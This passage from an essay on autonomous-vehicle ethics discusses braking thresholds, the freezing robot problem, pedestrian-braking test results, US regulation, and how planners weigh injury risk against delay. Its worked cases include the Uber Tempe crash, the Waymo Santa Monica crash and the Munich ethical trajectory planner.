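This delay built a decision about *F* and *M* into the software in advance. NTSB investigators accepted that a brief suppression may be technically reasonable, since engineers expect errors in an experimental system. A utilitarian could also defend it if an attentive operator would almost always step in. But this operator was streaming a television show on her phone and had been looking down for most of the last six seconds. She began to steer 0.02 seconds before the car hit the woman at 39 mph.

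Another rule, much harder to defend, applied when the car could no longer avoid a collision within its braking limit. The car was designed to sound an alert and slow down gradually, rather than brake as hard as it could to make the impact less severe. If it had braked at 7 m/s² from the moment the software predicted the collision, and the brakes had taken full effect at once, the impact speed would have been below 20 mph. No plausible way of weighing consequences would treat impacts at 39 and 20 mph as equally bad.

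The Volvo's factory-fitted emergency braking could also have acted, but Uber's system switched it off, partly because the two systems' radars interfered with each other. Volvo later simulated 20 variations of the woman's movement. With Volvo's system on, the car avoided her in 17 and hit her at less than 10 mph in the other three, though the simulation assumed ideal sensors.

The NTSB named the operator's distraction as the probable cause and listed Uber's poor risk assessment and supervision as contributing factors. It also listed the woman's crossing outside a crosswalk as a factor, and her blood contained a high level of methamphetamine. After the crash, Uber made the software keep an object's history when its classification changed and treat crossing between junctions as a possible goal. It also removed the one-second delay and allowed full braking even when it could only reduce the force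 of a collision. In Uber's simulation of the crash, the revised software recognised the woman 88 m away and began braking more than four seconds before the original impact time. Uber reported no increase in false alarms, but it was now testing at no more than 25 mph, so this is only weak evidence that the delay had been unnecessary at 45 mph.

### The freezing robot problem

Caution can also leave a robot unable to move, which roboticists call the freezing robot problem. Suppose a car needs to turn across a busy crossing with twenty people on or near it. If each has a 1 in 100,000 chance of ending up in the car's path, the total risk is about 1 in 5,000. If the car is programmed to move only when the risk is at most 1 in 10,000, it will wait. Other people arrive in the meantime, so the risk may never fall to that limit.

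*Getting Robots Unfrozen and Unlost in Dense Pedestrian Crowds* (2018) describes one cause of freezing as an "uncertainty explosion". A cautious forecast covers every place that each person might go, and in a dense crowd these areas together block every route. According to the same paper, even a robot that knew exactly where everyone was going could freeze if its planner had no model of cooperation between people and robots. People walking toward a robot usually shift a little to one side and expect it to do the same. A planner that doesn't account for this will look for a route around the whole group, and there may not be one.

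In the expected-utility formula that Kuipers quotes, the probability of each outcome depends on the robot's own action. A planner that freezes in a crowd uses the same forecast of the crowd for every action, as if nobody would react to the robot. Winfield's rescue robot relied on such reactions to turn the robot standing in for a human away from the hole.

*Frozone* (2020) presents a method for keeping robots out of situations where they might freeze and get in pedestrians' way. The method tracks pedestrians with an ordinary camera, works out the zone in which the robot might freeze, and calculates how far to turn to avoid it. Robots using it froze less often than those using the methods it was compared with, but according to the paper, they cannot avoid freezing altogether without human cooperation.

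For a utilitarian, the harm of standing still grows with every minute of delay. A car could often get through by edging forward and relying on people to step back, but the calculation should also include the risk to people who do not notice the car or cannot move quickly, and the delay to those who step back. Speed makes a large difference, because a bump at walking pace does much less damage than a collision at 40 mph. If *M* falls from 10,000 times *F* to 50 times *F*, the threshold rises from about 1 in 10,000 to about 1 in 50, so a car that was right to stop when travelling fast may be right to creep forward at walking pace.

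### Braking for pedestrians in the dark

Most cars that brake automatically for pedestrians still have a human driver. Pedestrian automatic emergency braking applies the brakes if a collision is imminent and the driver does not react. This is a narrower task than driving, but it involves the same trade-off between missed pedestrians and false alarms. Independent laboratories test these systems.

The systems work reasonably well in daylight. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research organisation funded by US car insurers, has found that they cut pedestrian crashes by 27% overall. However, IIHS's *High-visibility clothing may thwart pedestrian crash prevention sensors* (2025) reports that they have almost no effect on dark roads. This is a serious weakness because more than 75% of US pedestrian deaths happen after dark, according to AAA, the American motoring association.

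Kidd and Spivey (2025) investigated the problem for IIHS in *A case study of nighttime pedestrian automatic emergency braking performance*, using three cars from the 2023 model year. Each drove at 25 mph toward an adult-sized dummy crossing the road at night. The researchers varied the street lighting and the dummy's clothes. One outfit was black with reflective strips on the limbs, similar to the pattern on road workers' outfits. The table gives the average reduction in speed with low-beam headlights, where 100% means that the car stopped in time.

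| Car and street lighting | Black clothing | Reflective jacket | Reflective strips | White clothing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honda CR-V, none | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Honda CR-V, 20 lux | 39% | 0% | 0% | 62% |
| Mazda CX-5, none | 30% | 53% | 0% | 38% |
| Mazda CX-5, 20 lux | 84% | 62% | 0% | 32% |
| Subaru Forester, none | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Subaru Forester, 20 lux | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |

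Over all the trials, the Honda hit the dummy 84% of the time and the Mazda 88%, while the Subaru hit it once. Neither the Honda nor the Mazda slowed when the dummy wore reflective strips, which help human drivers recognise a moving person. More light did not always help. With the dummy in white, the Honda slowed by 95% at 10 lux but only 62% at 20 lux, the level that federal guidance recommends. Three cars are too few to represent the market, but the Subaru's results show that a 2023 production car could do the task.

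Newer cars do better. AAA's *Pedestrian Automatic Emergency Braking Evaluation* (2025) tested four cars from the 2024 and 2025 model years, also at 25 mph. At night, they avoided an adult dummy in ordinary clothes in 60% of runs, compared with 0% in a similar test in 2019. High-visibility clothing did not worsen the results by day, when the cars avoided the dummy in 95% of runs. At night, its effects ranged from better avoidance to a complete failure to detect the dummy.

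The results may not carry over to children, as both studies used only an adult-sized dummy. A child is a smaller target and more easily hidden behind a parked car. IIHS includes a child dummy in its standard ratings. Heavier vehicles do more damage when they hit someone. In its first ratings of cargo vans and heavy-duty pickups, IIHS (2026) found that marginal and poor results were common, although two electric delivery vans earned a good rating for avoiding pedestrians.

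These figures are not success rates for driverless cars, because many of those cars carry lidar as well as cameras and radar. Lidar supplies its own light, so darkness affects it much less. In Tempe, the woman became visible in the forward camera's recording only about two seconds before impact, but the lidar had detected her more than three seconds earlier. The earlier detection gave the car time to stop, but its software failed to use that time.

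### The US rule on pedestrian braking

IIHS's *Automakers meet final goal of automatic braking commitment* (2026) reports that nearly all new light vehicles in the US now have some form of automatic emergency braking. Carmakers made this change under a voluntary pledge with a low standard. A system can meet it by slowing the car by 10 mph in a single test with another vehicle as the obstacle. Most current systems can also detect pedestrians, but no federal standard yet requires new cars to do so.

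In 2024, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road-safety regulator, adopted Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standard No. 127, which will require new light vehicles to brake automatically for pedestrians in daylight and darkness. That November, *Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards; Automatic Emergency Braking Systems for Light Vehicles* (Federal Register, 2024) corrected an error in the test with a pedestrian who crosses from behind an obstruction. In January 2025, the Alliance for Automotive Innovation (2025), which represents carmakers, challenged the standard in a federal appeals court. NHTSA had also planned to add pedestrian braking to its new-car ratings for the 2026 model year, but Shepardson (2025) reported that it had delayed this by a year at the industry's request.

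On 24 November 2026, NHTSA proposed moving the main deadline for the standard from September 2029 to September 2031. The proposal is open for public comment and the 2029 deadline still stands, although the headline of the agency's announcement, *Trump’s Transportation Department Extends Automatic Emergency Braking Mandate by Two Years*, presents the extension as settled. The agency's reason is that the technology "has not progressed as much as expected". In preliminary tests, cars from the 2025 model year could not consistently avoid contact at high speed or in low light. The standard covers speeds of up to 45 mph for pedestrians, according to Perez (2026), in *Feds Want to Delay Critical Automatic Emergency Braking Tech in New Cars*. IIHS and AAA ran their tests at only 25 mph.

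Advocates for Highway and Auto Safety, a campaign group, calls the delay unnecessary and says it puts everyone on the road at more risk. The disagreement is partly about *F* and *M* across a country's cars. If carmakers could have met the standard sooner, some pedestrians will die because of the two-year delay, but a rushed system might brake hard for nothing in millions of vehicles. NHTSA has asked for data on how often cars brake for nothing and how dangerous that is. Anyone who wants to set the threshold by its consequences will need that data.

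## Weighing injury against delay: how fast to pass parked cars

The braking threshold depends on *M*, how bad it is to fail to brake for a pedestrian, and *F*, how bad it is to brake for nothing. To put figures on these, a designer has to measure injury and delay in the same units. In an emergency the exact figures rarely matter, because almost any of them favour braking for a person in the road. They matter more when a car passes a row of parked cars and its sensors detect nobody. A child might step out from between two of the parked cars, but probably won't. Driving slowly would protect a child who did, but most of the time it only delays the car by a few seconds.

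### How harm becomes a number

Geisslinger, Poszler and Lienkamp (2022), in *An Ethical Trajectory Planning Algorithm for Autonomous Vehicles*, describe an open-source planner that estimates the harm of every collision a trajectory might lead to. Harm runs from 0 (no injury) to 1 (the greatest possible harm), and the planner calculates it in two steps. The first gives the change in one road user's velocity when they collide with another:

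Δ*v*₁ = *m*₂ / (*m*₁ + *m*₂) × √(*v*₁² + *v*₂² − 2*v*₁*v*₂ cos α)

Here *m* is mass, *v* is speed and α is the angle between the two directions of travel. The square root is the speed of one road user relative to the other, which is the sum of their speeds in a head-on collision and the difference in a rear-end collision. The fraction in front of the root gives the lighter party most of the shock. If a 2,000 kg car moving at 5.3 m/s hits a 30 kg child running across its path at 2 m/s, the child's velocity changes by 5.6 m/s and the car's by less than 0.1 m/s.

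The second step turns this change into harm with a logistic curve, which is S-shaped:

*H* = 1 / (1 + exp(*c*₀ − *c*₁Δ*v* − *c*ₐ))

The coefficient *c*₁ determines how steeply harm rises with the shock, *c*₀ determines how large a shock is needed to cause a given harm, and *c*ₐ adjusts for the area of impact. Geisslinger and colleagues estimated the coefficients from a US database of crash reports, separately for people inside vehicles and for unprotected people such as pedestrians and cyclists. The planner calculates risk by multiplying harm by the probability of the collision.

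The curve was fitted to the probability of an injury of at least level 3 on the Maximum Abbreviated Injury Scale (MAIS), which grades casualties by their worst injury. Level 1 is minor, level 2 moderate and level 3 serious. A harm of 0.5 therefore means a 50% chance of a serious injury or worse, not an injury half as bad as death. A death counts the same as a serious injury that heals, and a moderate injury doesn't count at all. Geisslinger and colleagues deliberately avoided judging whether death is worse than a lifelong disability, but adding up harms without ranking the two has the same effect as ranking them equal.

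A utilitarian would prefer to multiply the probability of each grade of injury by how bad that grade is. *Will it stop?* (2026), which compares automatic braking with adaptive cruise control, estimates separate probabilities for minor, moderate, and serious or fatal injuries. Somebody must still decide how many minor injuries are as bad as one serious injury.

The Munich planner also ignores property damage and personal characteristics such as age and gender. Geisslinger and colleagues point out that ethics committees and the law in many countries require planners to ignore personal characteristics. But age could enter the calculation in two ways. A car might value a young person's life above an old person's, which the committees want to prevent. It might also predict that the same impact will injure an old person more badly, which is a matter of fact. *Predicting Autonomous Vehicle Collision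 Injury Severity Levels for Ethical Decision Making* (2022) lists age, impact speed and the size or type of vehicle as three main influences on a pedestrian's injuries. A planner that leaves out age will underestimate the danger to a frail pedestrian and may pass them too fast.

For pedestrians, *Safety benefit assessment of autonomous emergency braking and steering systems* (2019) estimates injury severity from impact speed alone. It uses an ordered probit model, which places all injuries on one underlying scale of severity with normally distributed variation, and divides the scale into slight, serious and fatal. Each extra km/h moves the average pedestrian up the scale by 0.033 standard deviations, so an extra 30 km/h moves them up by about one. For example, if 10% of pedestrians suffer at least a serious injury at 19 km/h, the model implies that 23% do at 36 km/h.

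That 10% is an assumption, and it may be too low. *Benefit evaluation of V2X-enhanced braking in view obstructed crossing use cases* (2025), which uses German crash data, puts cyclists' risk of severe or fatal injury above 20% at 20 km/h and at almost 80% at 60 km/h. But collisions that hurt nobody often go unreported, so curves based on reported crashes probably overstate the danger at low speeds.

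Fitting a separate curve for each grade of injury can give impossible results, such as a severe injury being more likely than an injury of any kind. *Momentum-Based Access and Speed Control for Improved Safety in Heterogeneous Road Networks* (2025) warns that one published curve for rear-end collisions, which gives the chance of at least a minor injury, agrees poorly with the curves for worse injuries when the change in speed exceeds 85 km/h. The ordered model avoids this problem because all its grades lie on the same scale.

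### The exchange rate between injury and time

A planner compares trajectories with a cost function, a formula that gives each one a single number, and picks the lowest. Geisslinger and colleagues add up three costs, for risk, discomfort and lost time. Leaving out discomfort, we can write the total as

*J* = *wR* + *T*

where *R* is the risk of injury, *T* is the travel time in seconds, and *w* is the number of seconds that count as much as one unit of harm. The slower of two trajectories wins if *w* times the reduction in risk is greater than the extra time. So *w* is an exchange rate between injury and time, and any cost function that includes both has one. Setting *w* to zero makes the car ignore pedestrians. Making it infinite means that no delay is too long for the slightest reduction in risk, and the car may never leave its parking space.

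Designers can set this rate without noticing. In the earlier table for braking and continuing, a pedestrian's death counted as −1000 and the passenger's delay as −1. If braking delays the passenger by ten seconds, these values make the death only as bad as 10,000 seconds of delay, which is less than three hours, or about $56 at $20 an hour.

Geisslinger and colleagues do not set the weights in their cost function. They want social consensus to determine the weights, and they plan to study users' preferences. They do set a maximum acceptable risk. The planner may choose a trajectory above this limit only if every alternative is at least as problematic, and it then considers only risk, not comfort or time. In their example, a car stays behind cyclists because overtaking them would exceed the limit. Below the limit, a faster journey can still justify a higher risk.

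### A child the car cannot detect

The Munich planner adds up risks only for road users it has detected. A child hidden behind a parked van adds nothing to the total, so the planner rates driving past at 5 m/s and at 11 m/s as equally safe and chooses the faster trajectory. No value of *w* can correct this, because *w* multiplies a risk of zero. The planner has to include the risk of hitting a child who might be hidden there.

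A partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP) is a mathematical model for choosing actions in such a situation. Roff (2018), in *The folly of trolleys*, written for the Brookings Institution, argues that driverless cars are likely to use one. In chess, a program has complete information about the board. A car's sensors have limited range, other objects block their view, and the scene changes while the software processes the readings. The model therefore distinguishes the true state of the street from what the car observes, and has these parts:

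- the possible states, such as "a child is behind the van" and "nobody is behind the van";
- the actions, such as driving at 5 or 8 m/s;
- the probability that each action leads from one state to another;
- the probability of each sensor reading in each state;
- a reward or cost for each state and action, which includes the exchange rate between injury and time.

The car keeps a belief, meaning a probability for each state, and updates it after every observation. Suppose the belief in a hidden child starts at 1 in 10,000. A camera then picks up a flicker of movement under the van, which has a 50% chance of appearing if a child is there and a 0.1% chance if nobody is. By Bayes' rule, the new probability is

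(0.0001 × 0.5) / (0.0001 × 0.5 + 0.9999 × 0.001) ≈ 0.048

or about 1 in 21. If the camera picks up no movement, the probability falls only to 1 in 20,000. Failing to detect a child is weak evidence that there is no child when the van would hide one anyway.

A policy assigns an action to each belief. The best policy is the one with the highest expected total reward over the whole sequence of decisions, with later rewards usually counting for slightly less. The value of a belief *b* is

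*V*(*b*) = max over *a* of [*R*(*b*, *a*) + γ Σ P(*o* | *b*, *a*) *V*(*b*′)]

*R*(*b*, *a*) is the expected immediate reward of action *a*, γ is the discount on later rewards, *o* is the next observation and *b*′ is the belief after it. The second term is why slowing down can make sense before anybody appears. A car at 5 m/s loses a little time now, but it can still stop if the next image shows a child. Winfield's consequence engine could not score an action higher for keeping later options open in this way. Under a POMDP, it can even be worth moving sideways in the lane just to see around the van.

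The calculation grows so quickly with the number of states and observations that exact solutions soon become impractical. Engineers use approximations instead, which Roff notes do not guarantee the best action. Roff also argues that engineers are responsible for the moral decisions, because those decisions lie in the objectives they choose. The car's starting belief deserves as much attention as the objectives, since it determines whether the car slows down before a pedestrian is visible.

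### How fast should the car go?

The following example is illustrative. A car drives past 100 m of parked cars, and a child steps out 5 m ahead of it. The car takes 0.3 seconds to react and then brakes at 7 m/s². If it cannot stop within the 5 m, it hits the child at

√(*v*² − 2 × 7 × (5 − 0.3*v*))

where *v* is its speed before braking.

| Speed | Distance before braking | Result | Time to travel 100 m |
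|---|---|---|---|
| 5 m/s (11 mph) | 1.5 m | Stops after 3.3 m | 20.0 s |
| 8 m/s (18 mph) | 2.4 m | Hits the child at 5.3 m/s (12 mph) | 12.5 s |
| 11 m/s (25 mph) | 3.3 m | Hits the child at 9.9 m/s (22 mph) | 9.1 s |

Increasing the car's speed by 38%, from 8 to 11 m/s, increases its impact speed by 88%. The faster car travels more of the 5 m before its brakes engage, and each metre of braking then reduces its speed by less.

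Driving at 5 instead of 8 m/s costs 7.5 seconds. If the passenger's time is worth 20 dollars an hour, that is about 4.2 cents. Now suppose that the impact at 5.3 m/s has a 10% chance of causing a serious injury, and that such an injury counts as a loss of 500,000 dollars. The expected loss from the impact is 50,000 dollars. If *p* is the probability that a child steps out 5 m ahead somewhere along the row, slowing down pays when

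*p* × 50,000 > 0.042

which means when *p* is above about 1 in 1.2 million. The next table changes one input at a time. Where the impact speed changes, the expected loss follows the slope of the published pedestrian curve.

| Change | Slowing from 8 to 5 m/s pays when the chance of a child exceeds |
|---|---|
| None | 1 in 1.2 million |
| Four passengers, each delayed at 20 dollars an hour | 1 in 300,000 |
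| Expected loss of 5,000 dollars | 1 in 120,000 |
| Expected loss of 500,000 dollars | 1 in 12 million |
| Weaker braking, at 5 m/s² | 1 in 1.4 million |
| Reaction time of 1 second | 1 in 900,000 |
| Child steps out 8 m ahead | Never, because the car can stop from either speed |

Apart from the last row, these changes move the threshold by a factor of ten at most. The chance of a child appearing varies far more. It might be 1 in 100 million on an industrial road at three in the morning and 1 in 10,000 outside a school just before lessons start. At the school, slowing down prevents an expected loss of 5 dollars for about 4 cents of delay, and a passenger's time would have to be worth 2,400 dollars an hour to reverse the result. On the industrial road, it prevents an expected loss of only a twentieth of a cent, so the car should stay at 8 m/s. The estimate of *p* usually determines whether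 the car should slow down, so a map that marks schools and their opening times may matter more than a precise dollar value for a broken leg.

The distance at which the child appears determines whether slowing down can help at all. At 8 m/s the car needs 7 m to stop, so a child who appears more than 7 m ahead is safe whether the car is driving at 8 m/s or 5 m/s. If the child appears 3 m ahead, a car driving at 5 m/s still hits the child, but it has slowed to 2 m/s by then. Driving further from the parked cars lets the sensors detect the child earlier, often while adding almost no travel time.

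The comparison between 5 and 8 m/s also leaves out better options. With these figures, the car can stop within 5 m at any speed up to 6.5 m/s. Driving at 6.5 m/s takes only 2.9 seconds longer than driving at 8 m/s, and is worthwhile if the probability of the child appearing is above about 1 in 3 million. Slowing further, to 5 m/s, would be worthwhile only if the child might appear closer than 5 m, which the car can't rule out in practice.

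### The Santa Monica crash

At about 8:30 a.m. on 23 January 2026, a Waymo car with nobody inside hit a nine-year-old girl near an elementary school in Santa Monica, California. She reported minor injuries. According to Waymo's *A commitment to transparency and road safety* (2026), the car detected her as soon as she began to emerge from behind a tall SUV, and braked from about 17 mph to under 6 mph before hitting her. Using a model of human driving, Waymo estimates that a fully attentive driver in the same situation would have hit her at about 14 mph. The company presents the difference as evidence that its system improves safety.

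The regulator's opening document, NHTSA's *Waymo AV striking a child in the area of a school* (2026), described a child running from behind a double-parked SUV. The preliminary crash report, NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Collision with Student Pedestrian* (2026), which draws on video from the car and a school surveillance camera, instead describes five vehicles queuing at a stop sign in the opposite lane. The girl got out of the right rear door of the fifth, moved toward its front, and crossed quickly between it and a Chevrolet Suburban that had stopped ahead. The Waymo car hit her near its front-right headlight. She had come from its left, so she had almost cleared its path.

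NTSB places the crash in a school zone with a limit of 25 mph, about 40 feet (12 m) beyond the end of an adjacent zone with a limit of 15 mph. At 17 mph, the car was well within the limit where it hit the girl. Santa Monica Next's *NTSB Offers Initial Assessment of Waymo Crash Near Grant Elementary* infers that it had probably been speeding moments before, in the slower zone. This is possible, but NTSB does not report it, and the car could also have sped up after leaving that zone. If reaction and braking took up about 6 m of the 12 m, a car leaving the slower zone at exactly 15 mph could have reached 17 mph with an ordinary acceleration of 1 m/s².

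Waymo's comparison with a human driver covers only the emergency, because the modelled human also starts at 17 mph. The car handled the emergency well. Assuming both brake at 7 m/s², reacting about 0.3 seconds sooner accounts for the car's impact at 6 mph rather than the human's 14. The decision to brake was easy, since no plausible exchange rate between injury and time would favour driving on toward a child in plain view. A simple braking reflex would have led to the same choice.

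The harder decision was how fast to drive before she appeared. Based on Waymo's figures, driving slightly slower would probably have prevented the collision. Under steady braking, the distance a car needs is proportional to the difference between the squares of its starting and final speeds. Slowing from 17 to 6 mph takes 17² − 6² = 253 units of distance, while stopping from 15 mph takes 15² = 225. A car at 15 mph that braked equally hard from the same point would have stopped just short of her. The margin is uncertain because Waymo's figures are rounded, but a slower car would also have covered less ground before its brakes engaged.

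If the car reacted in 0.3 seconds and a human would have taken 0.6, the human would still have stopped in time from 13 mph. Philip Koopman, a specialist in driverless-car safety at Carnegie Mellon University, argued in Axios' *Robot vs. human* (2026) that a careful, competent driver would have adjusted to the chaos of school drop-off, or taken another route, and avoided the panic stop. He noted that young drivers have quicker reflexes than old ones but much worse safety records. In *Is a Robotaxi Crash Really "Unavoidable"?*, he objects to companies calling a crash unavoidable when they consider only the last moments before it.

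A utilitarian who uses expected utility should judge the car's speed by what the car could have inferred beforehand, not by the fact that a child did step out. The car could have inferred a lot, because it had just dropped off a passenger in front of the school during normal drop-off hours. According to NHTSA, there were other children, a crossing guard and several double-parked vehicles nearby. In these conditions, the chance of a hidden child would be far above the thresholds in the worked example. Because the car was empty, slowing down would not have delayed a passenger, though it might have delayed the next customer or anyone driving behind.

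Still, many drivers would have gone faster. Billy Riggs, a professor at the University of San Francisco, pointed out in KQED's *Waymo Under Federal Investigation After Robotaxi Strikes Child Outside Elementary School* that Waymo's cars follow the speed limit, unlike many people in school zones, and that a faster collision would have been much more severe. With the same reaction and braking as before, a car at the legal 25 mph would have hit the girl at about 21 mph. So the Waymo car was probably safer than a typical driver but less cautious than it could have been with little added delay.

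NHTSA is investigating the car's earlier choice of speed, including whether it exercised "appropriate caution" given the school, the time of day and the young pedestrians nearby. It will also examine how the system is meant to behave in and around school zones. The agency asked Waymo how its cars identify school zones, work out the speed limit there, and detect children and groups of children. It also asked how many times each car had driven through a school zone, which would help estimate how often children step out in front of the cars. The public copy of Waymo's reply omits the answers. Missy Cummings, a former government adviser on road safety, told Axios that the company should release its video, including footage of what the girl was doing before she emerged.

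As of early December 2026, neither agency had announced a conclusion. NHTSA opened its investigation on 28 January. Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026) mentioned it in November without reporting an outcome, but the article is mainly about a separate inquiry into Waymo cars that passed school buses with flashing red lights. NTSB's final reports usually take 12 to 24 months, according to Koopman in *NTSB Investigates Waymo School Bus Incidents*, so its finding on the probable cause of the Santa Monica crash may not appear until 2027 or early 2028.

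### Objections to pricing injury

Many people find it repugnant to weigh a child's broken leg against 4 cents of a passenger's time. They object partly because an injury and a delay are different kinds of thing, and because pricing an injury makes it look like an ordinary business expense. The usual reply is that road authorities already make this trade. Geisslinger and colleagues observe that speed limits and rules on safe distances implicitly weigh risk against values such as traffic flow. A city could prevent many injuries by lowering every limit to 5 mph, but if it allows 25 mph, it accepts some of those injuries in return for faster journeys.

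We can work out the price implied by a given speed. Suppose a driver passes the parked cars at 8 instead of 5 m/s when the chance of a child is 1 in 100,000. If the driver has weighed the risk consistently, the expected loss from hitting the child must count as less than 4,200 dollars, because otherwise saving 4.2 cents would not be worth the risk. The calculation shows which price would justify the speed, but it doesn't show that anybody accepted that price, since the driver has probably never thought about it and a council may have chosen 25 mph simply because neighbouring cities use it.

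A more moderate critic might accept some trade-off but refuse to put a number on it, and tell the car to slow down wherever a child could be hidden. This rule is appealing on a school street, where the calculation also recommends slowing down. But a child could be hidden behind almost any parked car, so a designer has to decide how likely a hidden child must be before the car slows down. That threshold implies an exchange rate between injury and delay, as the braking threshold did.

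If the car values time by what passengers would pay to save it, it will drive faster past the same children when its passenger is rich. A passenger who would pay 200 dollars to save an hour, for example, would raise the threshold from 1 in 1.2 million to 1 in 120,000. A utilitarian should reject this, because utilitarianism compares welfare, and a dollar usually makes less difference to a rich person's welfare than to a poor person's. Using one value of time for everybody avoids the problem fairly well.

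The 7.5-second delay in the example matters only a little, but it still counts, even though nobody can do much with 7.5 seconds. A thousand such delays add up to more than two hours, and if each were worth nothing, the total would be worth nothing too. So the shortness of each delay doesn't by itself justify having the car always slow down.

The appeal to speed limits is weakest on who should decide how much weight to give injury against delay. A public authority sets speed limits, which everyone can read and voters can object to. A company can set the weight in private, and its customers are the passengers who save time, not the children who bear the risk. Geisslinger and colleagues want all road users to agree on the weights, which would meet this objection if agreement were possible. Even then, nobody outside a company could check that its cars followed the agreement unless the company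 published the weights they use or let a regulator inspect them.

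## Adding up risks that fall on different people

In the parked-car example, the trade-off was between one child's injury and one passenger's delay. On a busier road, a car can also shift risk from one person to another. If it drives between a cyclist and a truck, moving toward the truck makes the cyclist safer and the car's occupants less safe. Geisslinger and colleagues designed their open-source planner to distribute such risks fairly, and their university, TUM (2023), announced it as the first ethical algorithm to do so.

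### How the planner chooses a trajectory

The Munich planner repeats four steps:

1. It generates many trajectories by combining different sideways movements with different speeds, and calculates each road user's risk on each trajectory.
2. It sorts the trajectories into four levels of validity and keeps those in the highest level that contains any. A trajectory misses the top level if it is physically impossible, leads to a predicted collision, or exceeds the maximum acceptable risk.
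3. It calculates a cost for each trajectory it has kept.
4. The car follows the cheapest trajectory for one time step, and the planner starts again.

A neural network predicts where each road user will be at each moment, as a bell-shaped distribution around the most likely path. The planner uses these predictions to calculate each person's risk at each moment, and takes the highest value along the trajectory as that person's overall risk. This avoids counting the same collision several times, but it can underestimate the danger when a pedestrian might step out at any of several moments.

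The limit in step 2 can change what a car does even when no rule covers the manoeuvre. In the doctoral dissertation *An Ethical and Risk-aware Framework for Motion Planning of Autonomous Vehicles*, Geisslinger (2024) simulated a car behind a slow scooter on a country road with heavy oncoming traffic. Without a limit, the car overtook, because the planner accepts more risk the further the car falls below its target speed. With a limit of 1 in 10 million, it stayed behind the scooter.

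### The four principles

The cost in step 3 includes travel time and comfort, but most of the ethical considerations are in the cost of risk, which combines four principles. Let *n* be the number of road users, *R*ᵢ the risk to person *i*, and *H*ᵢ the harm that person would suffer in a collision.

The Bayes principle is the utilitarian part. Its cost is the average risk:

*B* = Σ *R*ᵢ / *n*

The equality principle penalises differences between people's risks. Its cost is the average difference over all pairs of road users:

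*E* = Σ |*R*ᵢ − *R*ⱼ| / (*n*(*n* − 1)/2)

The maximin principle comes from the philosopher John Rawls, whose theory of justice gives priority to the worst-off. Its cost depends on the worst harm that anyone could suffer, however improbable the collision:

*M* = (max *H*ᵢ)ᵞ

Harms are usually much larger than risks because they aren't multiplied by the small probabilities. The exponent γ, which is at least 1, shrinks the harms to a comparable size.

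The responsibility principle reduces the weight of people who are to blame for the danger they are in:

*D* = Σ *r*ᵢ*R*ᵢ

Here *r*ᵢ runs from 0, for someone who bears no responsibility, to just under 1. The complete cost of risk is

*w*₁*B* + *w*₂*E* + *w*₃*M* − (*w*₁/*n*)*D*

where the *w*s are the weights of the principles. This is the version in Geisslinger's dissertation. The earlier preprint has a misprint, with the Bayes term in place of the responsibility term at the end, so that the Bayes principle would cancel itself out.

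### Three trajectories compared

In this illustrative example, a car with one occupant is about to pass a pedestrian. On trajectory A, it keeps its speed but stays well away from the pedestrian, so a collision is unlikely but would be severe. On B, it passes slowly and closer, so a collision is ten times as likely but much milder. On C, it passes at a medium distance and brakes harder, which exposes the occupant to a worse impact from behind. Each person's risk is the probability of a collision multiplied by the harm it would do to them.

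| Trajectory | Pedestrian's risk | Occupant's risk | Average risk | Difference | Worst harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.0001 × 0.9 = 0.00009 | 0.001 × 0.05 = 0.00005 | 0.00007 | 0.00004 | 0.9 |
| B | 0.001 × 0.2 = 0.0002 | 0.001 × 0.05 = 0.00005 | 0.000125 | 0.00015 | 0.2 |
| C | 0.0002 × 0.5 = 0.0001 | 0.001 × 0.1 = 0.0001 | 0.0001 | 0 | 0.5 |

The Bayes principle favours A, which has the lowest average risk. Maximin favours B, which has the mildest worst case, and the equality principle favours C, where both people bear the same risk.

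On these figures, A is the hardest to argue against. C raises the pedestrian's risk from 9 to 10 in 100,000 and the occupant's from 5 to 10, so the equality principle makes both people worse off to make their risks equal. Philosophers call this the levelling-down objection. In Geisslinger's extreme case, equality alone would favour certain, maximal harm to two people over a 10% chance of slight harm to one of them.

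B more than doubles the pedestrian's risk without helping the occupant, but maximin is easier to defend here because the harm scale counts a death the same as a broken leg. An impact with a 90% chance of serious injury is surely much more likely to kill than one with a 20% chance, so a pedestrian who mainly wants to survive could reasonably prefer B. But that is a flaw in the scale. If it counted death as worse than a broken leg, the Bayes principle could take the difference into account without ignoring probability.

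The case against relying on the Bayes principle alone is stronger when one person bears all the risk. In another of Geisslinger's examples, the first option gives one person a 50% chance of the greatest possible harm (1) and leaves the other safe. The second gives both a 50% chance of a harm of 0.6. The first option is better under the Bayes principle because its risks add up to 0.5 instead of 0.6, but many people would find the second fairer. A utilitarian can reply that most of us are sometimes pedestrians and sometimes passengers, so choosing the lowest total risk benefits nearly everyone over a lifetime. This reply is weaker for pedestrians who never ride in such a car.

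### Choosing the weights

Since the principles can favour three different trajectories, a planner that combines them needs weights. Kirchmair and Paulo (2023) criticised this combination in *Taking ethics seriously in AV trajectory planning algorithms*. Tolksdorf, Tejada and colleagues (2026), in *Considering Perspectives for Automated Driving Ethics*, summarise the critique as saying that some of the principles are out of their original context and that they directly oppose each other in certain situations. The three trajectories support the second point. The first has some force against maximin, because Rawls was asking how to arrange a society's basic institutions, not how to compare small risks on a street.

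Geisslinger and colleagues do not seem to have published a direct reply. In a dissertation submitted a few months after the critique, Geisslinger answers more generally that philosophers look for consistent theories, whereas engineers try to improve on what exists, and that the planner is a first suggestion. Geisslinger also argues that each principle goes badly wrong on its own. Both points are reasonable, but when principles conflict, the weights in a weighted sum decide the outcome, so they need their own justification.

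Geisslinger ran an online survey in which participants answered nine questions about two imaginary people, without knowing which one they might be, an idea from Rawls. In one question, the first option gave one person an 80% chance of a harm of 0.6 and left the other safe. The second option gave one person a 70% chance of a harm of 0.4 and the other a 20% chance of the greatest possible harm. The total risk is 0.48 either way, so the answer shows whether a participant cares more about equality or about the worst case.

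Geisslinger calculated average weights of 53.5% for the Bayes principle, 34.7% for maximin and 11.7% for equality from the answers of 247 people. Some set of weights fitted all nine answers for about four in five participants, compared with about 7% of people who answer at random. This is decent evidence that people roughly weigh these principles against each other, but weak evidence of a social consensus. Participants disagreed widely, especially about maximin, and 80% of them were men, most were in their twenties, and most were German.

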